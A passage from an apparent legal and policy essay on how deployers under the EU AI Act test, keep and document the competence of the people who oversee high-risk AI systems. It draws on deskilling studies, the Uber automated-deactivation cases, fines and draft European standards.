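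The time that testing takes is a fair objection, though a deployer doesn't need a research programme to test its own staff. It only has to find out whether these people catch this system's errors, not whether the result holds anywhere else. Even so, if two specialists each spend ten minutes on each of 100 cases to settle the answers, that takes 33 hours of specialist time before any overseer is tested. A hospital that will use the same cases for 40 doctors can justify this, but it is harder to justify for the 30-person pump maker, which could read about 400 CVs in the same time.

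A small firm could instead ask the provider for 10 or 20 ready-made cases with answers. That is too few to prove that the production manager is good at catching errors, but if she misses most of the errors, the firm will know that she needs help before she starts.

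## Keeping overseers competent over time

Article 26(2) requires overseers to *have* the necessary competence, so a deployer presumably has to keep them competent for as long as it uses the system. A test shows only what an overseer can do on the day she takes it. She may later lose her skill because the system now does the task for her, which researchers call deskilling, or the provider may change the system so that it makes errors she has never learned to recognise.

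### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) described how operators can lose their skills in industrial plants where automatic controls have replaced manual work. The operator watches the controls and, if they fail, takes over or calls someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what went wrong. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one" (quoted in *AI and the ironies of automation*).

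Automation therefore removes the practice its supervisors need. It also requires them to have more skill, because a person usually has to step in when something has already gone wrong, often at short notice, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out.

The argument is strongest where the overseer only watches the system. It is weaker for a radiologist who reads every scan before she sees the software's marks, because she still practises reading scans.

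### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI polyp-detection software in late 2021, with the software on for some days and off for others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

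The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms.

The two groups of patients may still have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients, so the researchers could not fully check whether the later patients were less likely to have adenomas. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell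 most at the two clinics where they had been highest at the start. This could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Even with the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same product had increased detection by about a fifth, which would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less thorough even when they had help.

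If the software did cause the decline, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to such software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. The doctors may have kept the skill but stopped using it fully, in which case more practice might not help.

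### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that increase disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctors did the examinations.

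Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so deskilling might be temporary. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this explanation less convincing. At the centre it studied, half of the examination rooms had AI, and doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Their detection without AI did not decline, although ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

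The Norwegian results do not rule out deskilling either. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Okumura's group says in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies differ too much in length, population and method to support definite conclusions.

An older study of accountants may be more relevant to people who oversee decisions about jobs or benefits. The accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The evidence therefore better supports a concern that people lose skills they haven't used for years than a prediction that every overseer will get worse within months.

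Some loss of skill may also be harmless. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise one part of a task less and focus more on others. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. For example, a doctor who approves insulin doses could become slower at calculating them by hand but still recognise a dangerous one. The competence profile shows which skills the deployer has to protect.

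### When the system changes

An update can make an overseer less effective even if she has forgotten nothing. Suppose the Dublin recruiter has learned that the CV tool leaves the "university" field blank when it can't read a qualification, so she checks every blank. The provider then releases a version that fills in its best guess instead. In this invented example, she catches 90% of the errors that leave a blank and 20% of those that don't.

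| Per 1,000 CVs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that leave a blank field | 40 | 0 |
| Other errors | 10 | 30 |
| Errors the recruiter catches | 38 | 6 |
| Errors that get past her | 12 | 24 |

The provider could truthfully advertise that accuracy had risen from 95% to 97%, yet twice as many errors would get past the recruiter. Her experience with the old version could add to the problem if she took a completed field as a sign that the tool had read the CV correctly.

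In its insulin pump example, AESIA recommends a plan for training and continuous evaluation, with special attention to new versions of the data or the model. New data might cover additional illnesses or compounds, and a new model might change the timing of injections. A doctor who has never prescribed one of the new compounds needs to learn about the drug as well as the software, so a technical briefing from the provider may not be enough.

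The deployer first has to know that the system has changed. Under Article 13(3), the instructions for use must describe any changes the provider had planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment, as well as necessary maintenance, including software updates. The deployer's contract should also require the provider to give notice of other updates. The deployer can check for changes by running the same old cases through the system every month and comparing the results.

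### What the remedies cost

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". A deployer therefore has to choose between remedies with little direct evidence behind them, which makes their costs more important to the choice.

**Regular unaided work.** van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Switching it off in live work may harm patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per 100 when they had AI, but the experienced ones found no more than before. The harm would therefore be greatest for patients of inexperienced doctors, who have the most to learn from working unaided.

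An overseer who works with documents or stored images can practise by judging a case before she sees the system's output, so nobody loses the system's help. If the Dublin recruiter did this for 100 of the 1,000 CVs she handles each year, it would take her about eight hours. The Polish results are a reason not to expect too much from this, since those doctors had plenty of unaided practice. But judging first may also keep the overseer's attention on the case, which practice on separate days would not do.

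Supporters of unaided work often point to pilots. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, says that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot and that knowledge workers need similar practice, but it cites no rule. EU licensing rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs, approaches and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or a full flight simulator, but do not set a number of hours to fly by hand. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate, but did not require it.

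Some evidence supports the concern about pilots. In their reply to the letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy automation had reduced pilots' manual skills. But this doesn't show that three landings in 90 days are enough to preserve those skills, or that a similar rule would work for recruiters. The licensing rule is mainly useful as a model for writing a requirement, because it specifies the task, the minimum number of repetitions and the period, and allows the task to be done in a simulator.

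An organisation can rotate people between overseeing the system and doing the work themselves. A benefits official might spend three months a year deciding appeals without it, for example. This gives her longer practice on real cases and lets somebody else replace her when she is ill. However, the organisation has to train and test at least two people for each post, and a small firm may not have a second person. An official who returns after three months may also have missed an update. The accountants' experience suggests that long uninterrupted reliance on a system is risky, but it doesn't show how often people should rotate.

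**Retesting.** A retest can reveal a loss of skill or an unfamiliar kind of error, but it doesn't fix either. Retesting after an update should cost less than the first seeded-error test because the specialists' answers usually remain valid. For example, a candidate's French degree is the same whichever version processes her CV. The deployer can run the old cases through the new version to find the ones it now gets wrong, and add a few that the overseers haven't seen.

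There is little evidence on how often to retest overseers when the system has not changed. A cautious schedule would be to test them before the deployer introduces the system, three months later, and then once a year. Without the first test, nobody can tell whether an overseer has lost a skill or never had it. The three-month test would catch a decline as rapid as the one reported in Poland, if that decline was real.

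A retest can't reliably detect a modest decline in one overseer's performance, though. The deployer would need about 290 planted errors in each of the two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the overseer's catch rate from 80% to 70%. It could instead combine the results of 15 overseers who each judge 20 errors, which would show roughly whether the group is getting worse but not which overseers need help.

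Refresher courses are the cheapest remedy and the easiest to document. They suit updates well, because an overseer who doesn't know that blank fields have disappeared can learn it in a few minutes from some examples. They are less likely to restore a skill lost through lack of practice. The half-day face-comparison course that Towler and colleagues tested did not make staff more accurate.

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026), a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found broad support for measures against deskilling. The survey collected opinions rather than performance data, so it does not show that these measures work.

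Given this evidence, most deployers should start by having overseers judge a sample of cases before seeing the system's output, and by briefing and retesting them after any update that changes the system's results on known cases. Rotating overseers through the task itself costs more, but is worth it where they would otherwise go years without doing it.

### New staff who never did the task without AI

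Refresher courses and retests are meant for overseers who once had the skill. A recruiter who joins the Dublin company in 2030 may never have ranked applicants without a tool. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) uses the term "never-skilling" for a person's failure to develop an ability because AI does the thinking that would have built it.

In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is close to what an overseer has to do. The trial covered one short task, so it can't show what people learn over a year with such a tool.

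Other results are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than conventionally trained doctors, but the study included only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them an expert's movements. They still did better than a control group when they worked without the guidance.

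The difference may be partly due to how much of the task the AI does while people are learning it. The surgical trainees made every stitch themselves, whereas an engineer can let an AI assistant write the code. A tool that shows a new recruiter a finished ranking is more like the coding assistant, because she can approve the list without comparing the applicants herself.

Good results with AI do not show that a trainee has learned the task. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped these endoscopists detect more adenomas. It did not establish how well they perform without AI after training, and called this the priority question for research. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports a journal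 editorial's warning that AI could become a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees and structured tests of competence. Before a new recruiter oversees the tool, the Dublin company could have her rank 200 old CVs by hand and review 50 of them with an experienced colleague. At five minutes per CV, this would take her about 21 hours and her colleague about four. She would also need to know how the candidates did at interview or in the job, or she might only learn to copy her colleague's preferences.

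This depends on the company still having an experienced colleague. If the man who recruited in France is the only employee who understands French degrees, someone should learn from him before he retires, or the company will have to find that expertise elsewhere.

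## Showing and judging that an overseer was competent

A deployer that has chosen, trained and tested its overseers carefully may still have to prove it to an inspector or a court. Article 26 does not require it to keep records on them. Osborne Clarke's redline shows that the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities. The logs may record who approved an output and when, but not why the deployer thought that person was competent to judge it.

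Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator can see only procedure, such as whether a deployer assigned and trained an overseer, and that this is a poor proxy for ability. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites a study of 40 clinicians who looked for knee-ligament ruptures on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, and a regulator could not have learned that from their medical qualifications. But a regulator can see more than Bauer allows, because a deployer can also record how an overseer did on cases with known answers.

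### What to put in the record

A persuasive record contains:

- the errors the deployer expected the overseer to catch, taken from the competence profile
- its reasons for choosing her, including what she has done in the field
- the training she received, with the materials as well as the certificate
- her test results for each type of error, including how often she challenged correct outputs
- the version of the system that the training and the test relate to.

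The list of errors comes first because nobody can tell without it whether the training and the test were relevant. The system version matters because updates can introduce new errors. Article 26(2) also requires the overseer to have authority and support, so the deployer should record what she may change without asking anyone and how much time she has for each case.

Every entry needs a date, because a list of errors written after a complaint is weak evidence of what the deployer foresaw. Six months is a short time to keep logs if people can challenge a decision for longer, so the deployer should keep the overseer's record and the matching logs for as long as a challenge is possible, as far as data protection law allows.

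Accurate test records can be used against a deployer, which may tempt it not to test its overseers. If a test shows that an overseer misses most errors of one kind and the deployer does nothing, the result is strong evidence for a claimant. But a deployer that never tests must still appoint competent people, and it will learn about their weaknesses only after their mistakes harm someone.

### What a certificate or job title proves

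A certificate of attendance doesn't show that an overseer is competent. If the course ended with a marked exam, an inspector should ask to see the questions, because a general AI exam may not have covered the overseer's system and almost certainly didn't cover the field she works in.

Independent certification is stronger evidence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft standard for bodies that certify people, covers assessment and examination under a certification scheme. But a certificate is evidence only of the competence its scheme assesses, so one for data analysts would not show that the holder can apply benefits law.

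A job title proves little, because the employer chose it. A "senior benefits officer" may have decided claims for ten years or managed the people who did. A medical licence is stronger evidence, because the holder had to meet an outside standard, but it doesn't show that a dermatologist can read mammograms. In each case, the inspector should ask what work the person has done and how recently.

### Two files from one benefits office

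Suppose a town's benefits office uses an AI system, first sold in 2028, to recommend whether people should receive income support. A caseworker called Marta reviews the recommendations. In 2029 she approves its recommendation to refuse a taxi driver's claim. The system had counted the driver's takings as income without deducting her fuel and licence costs, which put her above the income limit. The driver complains, and an inspector asks why the office considered Marta competent.

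The table shows two versions of the file the office might produce.

| | Weak file | Strong file |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to catch | "Check recommendations for mistakes" | One-off back payments counted as monthly income, wrong household members, business costs ignored |
| Reasons for choosing Marta | Her title, senior benefits officer | Eight years of deciding income-support claims, with examples of her decisions |
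| Training | A certificate for a two-hour online AI course | Half a day on this system, with 40 processed claims and the right answers |
| Results | She overrides 3% of recommendations | She caught 51 of 60 planted errors and challenged 9 of 120 correct outputs |
| System version | Not stated | 2.1, the version that processed the taxi driver's claim |
| What the office did next | Nothing recorded | It told staff to send self-employed claimants to a colleague who can read business accounts |

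The inspector can conclude from the weak file that the office gave Marta the task and that she took a course. The override rate adds little evidence. But the file doesn't prove that she is incompetent, because Article 26(2) concerns her ability and not the quality of the office's paperwork. So the inspector should give her some old claims, including one with business accounts, and ask her to explain her decisions. If she can't say which costs a taxi driver may deduct, the office has a serious problem, because self-employed claimants were easy to foresee.

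The strong file supports more definite conclusions. Marta caught 51 of 60 errors, or 85% (95% Wilson interval 74–92%). She caught 24 of 25 errors about back payments and 23 of 25 about households, but only 4 of 10 about business costs. She was evidently good at catching the first two types and probably poor at catching the third, and the office knew this and acted on it.

The taxi driver's claim did not reach the colleague. If that was because staff referred only claims with a box marked "self-employed" ticked, and the driver had left it blank, the fault would lie mainly in the referral rule. The office would still have to explain why it relied on a box that people often leave blank, and it would have to correct the refusal whoever was to blame.

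The inspector should also compare the file with the logs. If Marta had ten minutes per claim in the test but approved 160 recommendations in a seven-hour day, she had less than three minutes for each. Her test score would then be weak evidence of how well she does her daily work, and the office might have breached Article 26(2) by failing to support her, even though she was competent.

Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often anyone should re-evaluate oversight, or whether evidence of non-compliance should trigger a checklist assessment. A complaint like the taxi driver's is a sensible trigger, but authorities should also inspect some offices at random, because many people whose claims fail will never learn that a system misread their accounts.

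### The Uber drivers' case

Courts have already examined human reviewers under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The best-known case concerns drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud.

Uber won at first, when the Amsterdam District Court found in 2021 that there had been "meaningful human intervention". The court relied on Uber's explanation, recounted in De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, that a specialised team investigated each signal using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and that two members had to agree before an account was deactivated.

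The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument and found that the reviews in this case were only a symbolic act. It also held that Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the deactivations rested solely on automated decision-making. Uber had had no personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Eurofound adds that Uber incurred penalties of €584,000 in October 2023.

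The two courts therefore reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of review. A specialised team, a protocol and a unanimity rule describe only how a review should work, so a deployer needs evidence of what reviewers did in particular cases, such as the documents they opened and the signals they rejected.

The judgment is weaker authority on what reviewers must know, because finding that a review was symbolic does not establish which qualifications would have made it adequate. Anyone relying on the court's remarks about the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge should quote the Dutch judgment itself, because short summaries conflict even on the outcome. WageIndicator's summary describes the human intervention as meaningful, while Eurofound and BDK Advokati report the opposite.

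The judgment was one of three that the court gave that day about Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, writes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the companies' algorithms. Zwenneblog (2023), a Dutch law blog, discusses whether one of the judgments partly reversed the burden of proof. This matters because neither a driver nor a benefit claimant can see what happens inside an organisation's review team. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no such provision, so a court might expect less proof from a deployer under the Act.

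The court's method should carry over to the AI Act more easily than its legal test. A judge applying Article 26(2) can also examine what the person did instead of relying on the label "human in the loop". But a review can count as real human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR and still be incompetent. If Marta had spent half an hour on the taxi driver's claim and then applied the wrong rule on costs, her review would not have been symbolic, but she might still have lacked the necessary competence. The Uber judgment is therefore more useful for showing that oversight was inadequate than for showing that it was good enough.

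In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice also considered how decisions are made in practice. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The same reasoning could apply to an office whose overseers almost always follow the system, even if a human signs each letter.

Data protection authorities can impose large penalties too. The Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million, according to *Automated decisions*, an account of the case by the French authority, CNIL. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in some suspensions and deactivations. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*, the case concerned events from 2018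 to 2022, and Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations. Because the authority found that no human had intervened in those cases, its decision doesn't help much in judging how competent a reviewer must be. It does show that a deployer can face serious liability for poor oversight before Article 26 applies.

### Describing oversight in the impact assessment

The town must also assess how the system may affect fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III systems. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The Dublin company is an ordinary private employer, so it does not have to do this assessment.

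Under Article 27(1)(e), the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". This provision does not mention competence, so an office could probably comply with its wording without explaining why it chose Marta. But the assessment must also identify the groups likely to be affected and their specific risks of harm. If an office lists self-employed people as a group at risk but describes its oversight as "review by trained staff", it has not shown that those staff can recognise the risks to that group.

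A better description would say that caseworkers experienced in income-support law review every refusal, that a colleague who can read accounts handles self-employed claims, and that the office tests them all on known errors. It need not name anyone or include individual scores, which can stay in the internal file.

The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its assessment, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. An inspector can later compare the assessment with the staff rota. If the deployer promised experienced caseworkers and used temporary staff, the assessment would be evidence against it. The deployer must also update the information if it considers that an element has changed, such as when the colleague who read accounts has left. Since the 2026 amendment, it can refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating material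 from it that already meets the requirement.

### Fines and other consequences

Under Article 99(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, whereas the 30-person pump maker, if its turnover were €6 million, could be fined no more than €180,000. When setting a fine, an authority must consider, among other things, whether the deployer acted negligently and what measures it had taken, so a good record can reduce a fine even if it doesn't prevent one.

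The town may not face a fine, because Article 99(8) lets each Member State decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. It could still have to change its oversight or stop using the system. Any organisation that alters its records after the event also risks a fine under Article 99(5) of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request.

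Article 99 sets no EU-wide maximum fine for failing to support AI literacy under Article 4 or for breaching Article 27, although Member States can set their own penalties. A deployer that neglects literacy and appoints an incompetent overseer therefore risks much more for the appointment.

None of these fines compensates the taxi driver. She can appeal against the refusal under national law, and a court may overturn it because the office ignored her costs, without deciding whether Marta was competent. Suing for damages could be harder, because she might have to prove what went wrong inside the office. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did, but the Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, as Bauer notes. The new Product Liability Directive, which Member States must transpose by 9 December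 2026, makes it easier to prove claims about defective products, but it does not regulate a deployer's choice of overseers.

### The draft European standards

A technical standard could eventually make competence easier to judge. The closest so far is prEN 18229-3, a draft on human oversight from the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British draft to 30 July 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, published its version on 7 August, with a public enquiry until 7 October 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard was still a draft when the enquiry ended, and its wording may change because the committee must now consider comments from all the participating countries.

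The draft mainly addresses providers, which limits how much it can help a deployer. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as primarily for organisations, in any sector, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. That presumption covers the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, but not Article 26, so a benefits office could buy a conforming system and still appoint someone who isn't competent to oversee it.

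The draft's treatment of competence seems narrow. DIN's contents list includes clauses on reviewing oversight assignments, testing for automation bias and training material for designated overseers. Only one heading mentions competency, and it concerns people who manually review remote biometric identifications. The clause on instructions for use may go further. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (February 2026), published by the German engineering association VDE, the coming standard would cover the competency requirements for a deployer's overseers that providers should state in their instructions.

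VDE was describing an earlier plan, though, in which a single part covered logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) refers to the same combined draft, but CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now titles part 1 "Logging". If the final part 3 requires providers to state what overseers must know, it will affect deployers indirectly, because Article 26(1) obliges them to follow the provider's instructions. An inspector could then compare Marta's record with the provider's list.

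The same committee has drafted a much fuller competence standard for AI ethicists, a role the Act does not require anyone to appoint. CEN's draft *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (prEN 18274, 2025) defines competence as the "demonstrated ability to apply knowledge, skills and attitudes for achieving observable results". For each competence, ethicists must show relevant knowledge through qualifications and experience, and skills through the ability to carry out managerial or technical tasks. The draft sets no proficiency levels but is meant as a basis for a certification scheme. It is further along than the oversight standard. Its enquiry closed in December 2025, and DIN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) lists a final draft dated April 2026.

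A deployer could use that definition for its overseers, since it treats competence as something a person can demonstrate and separates knowledge from skill. But the deployer should not assume that a certified ethicist is already qualified to be an overseer. The draft describes ethicists mainly as advisers who leave final decisions to the organisation's leadership, while an overseer must be able to override an output herself. An ethicist might have warned the benefits office that its system could treat self-employed people unfairly, but the office would still need someone who knows which costs a taxi driver can deduct.
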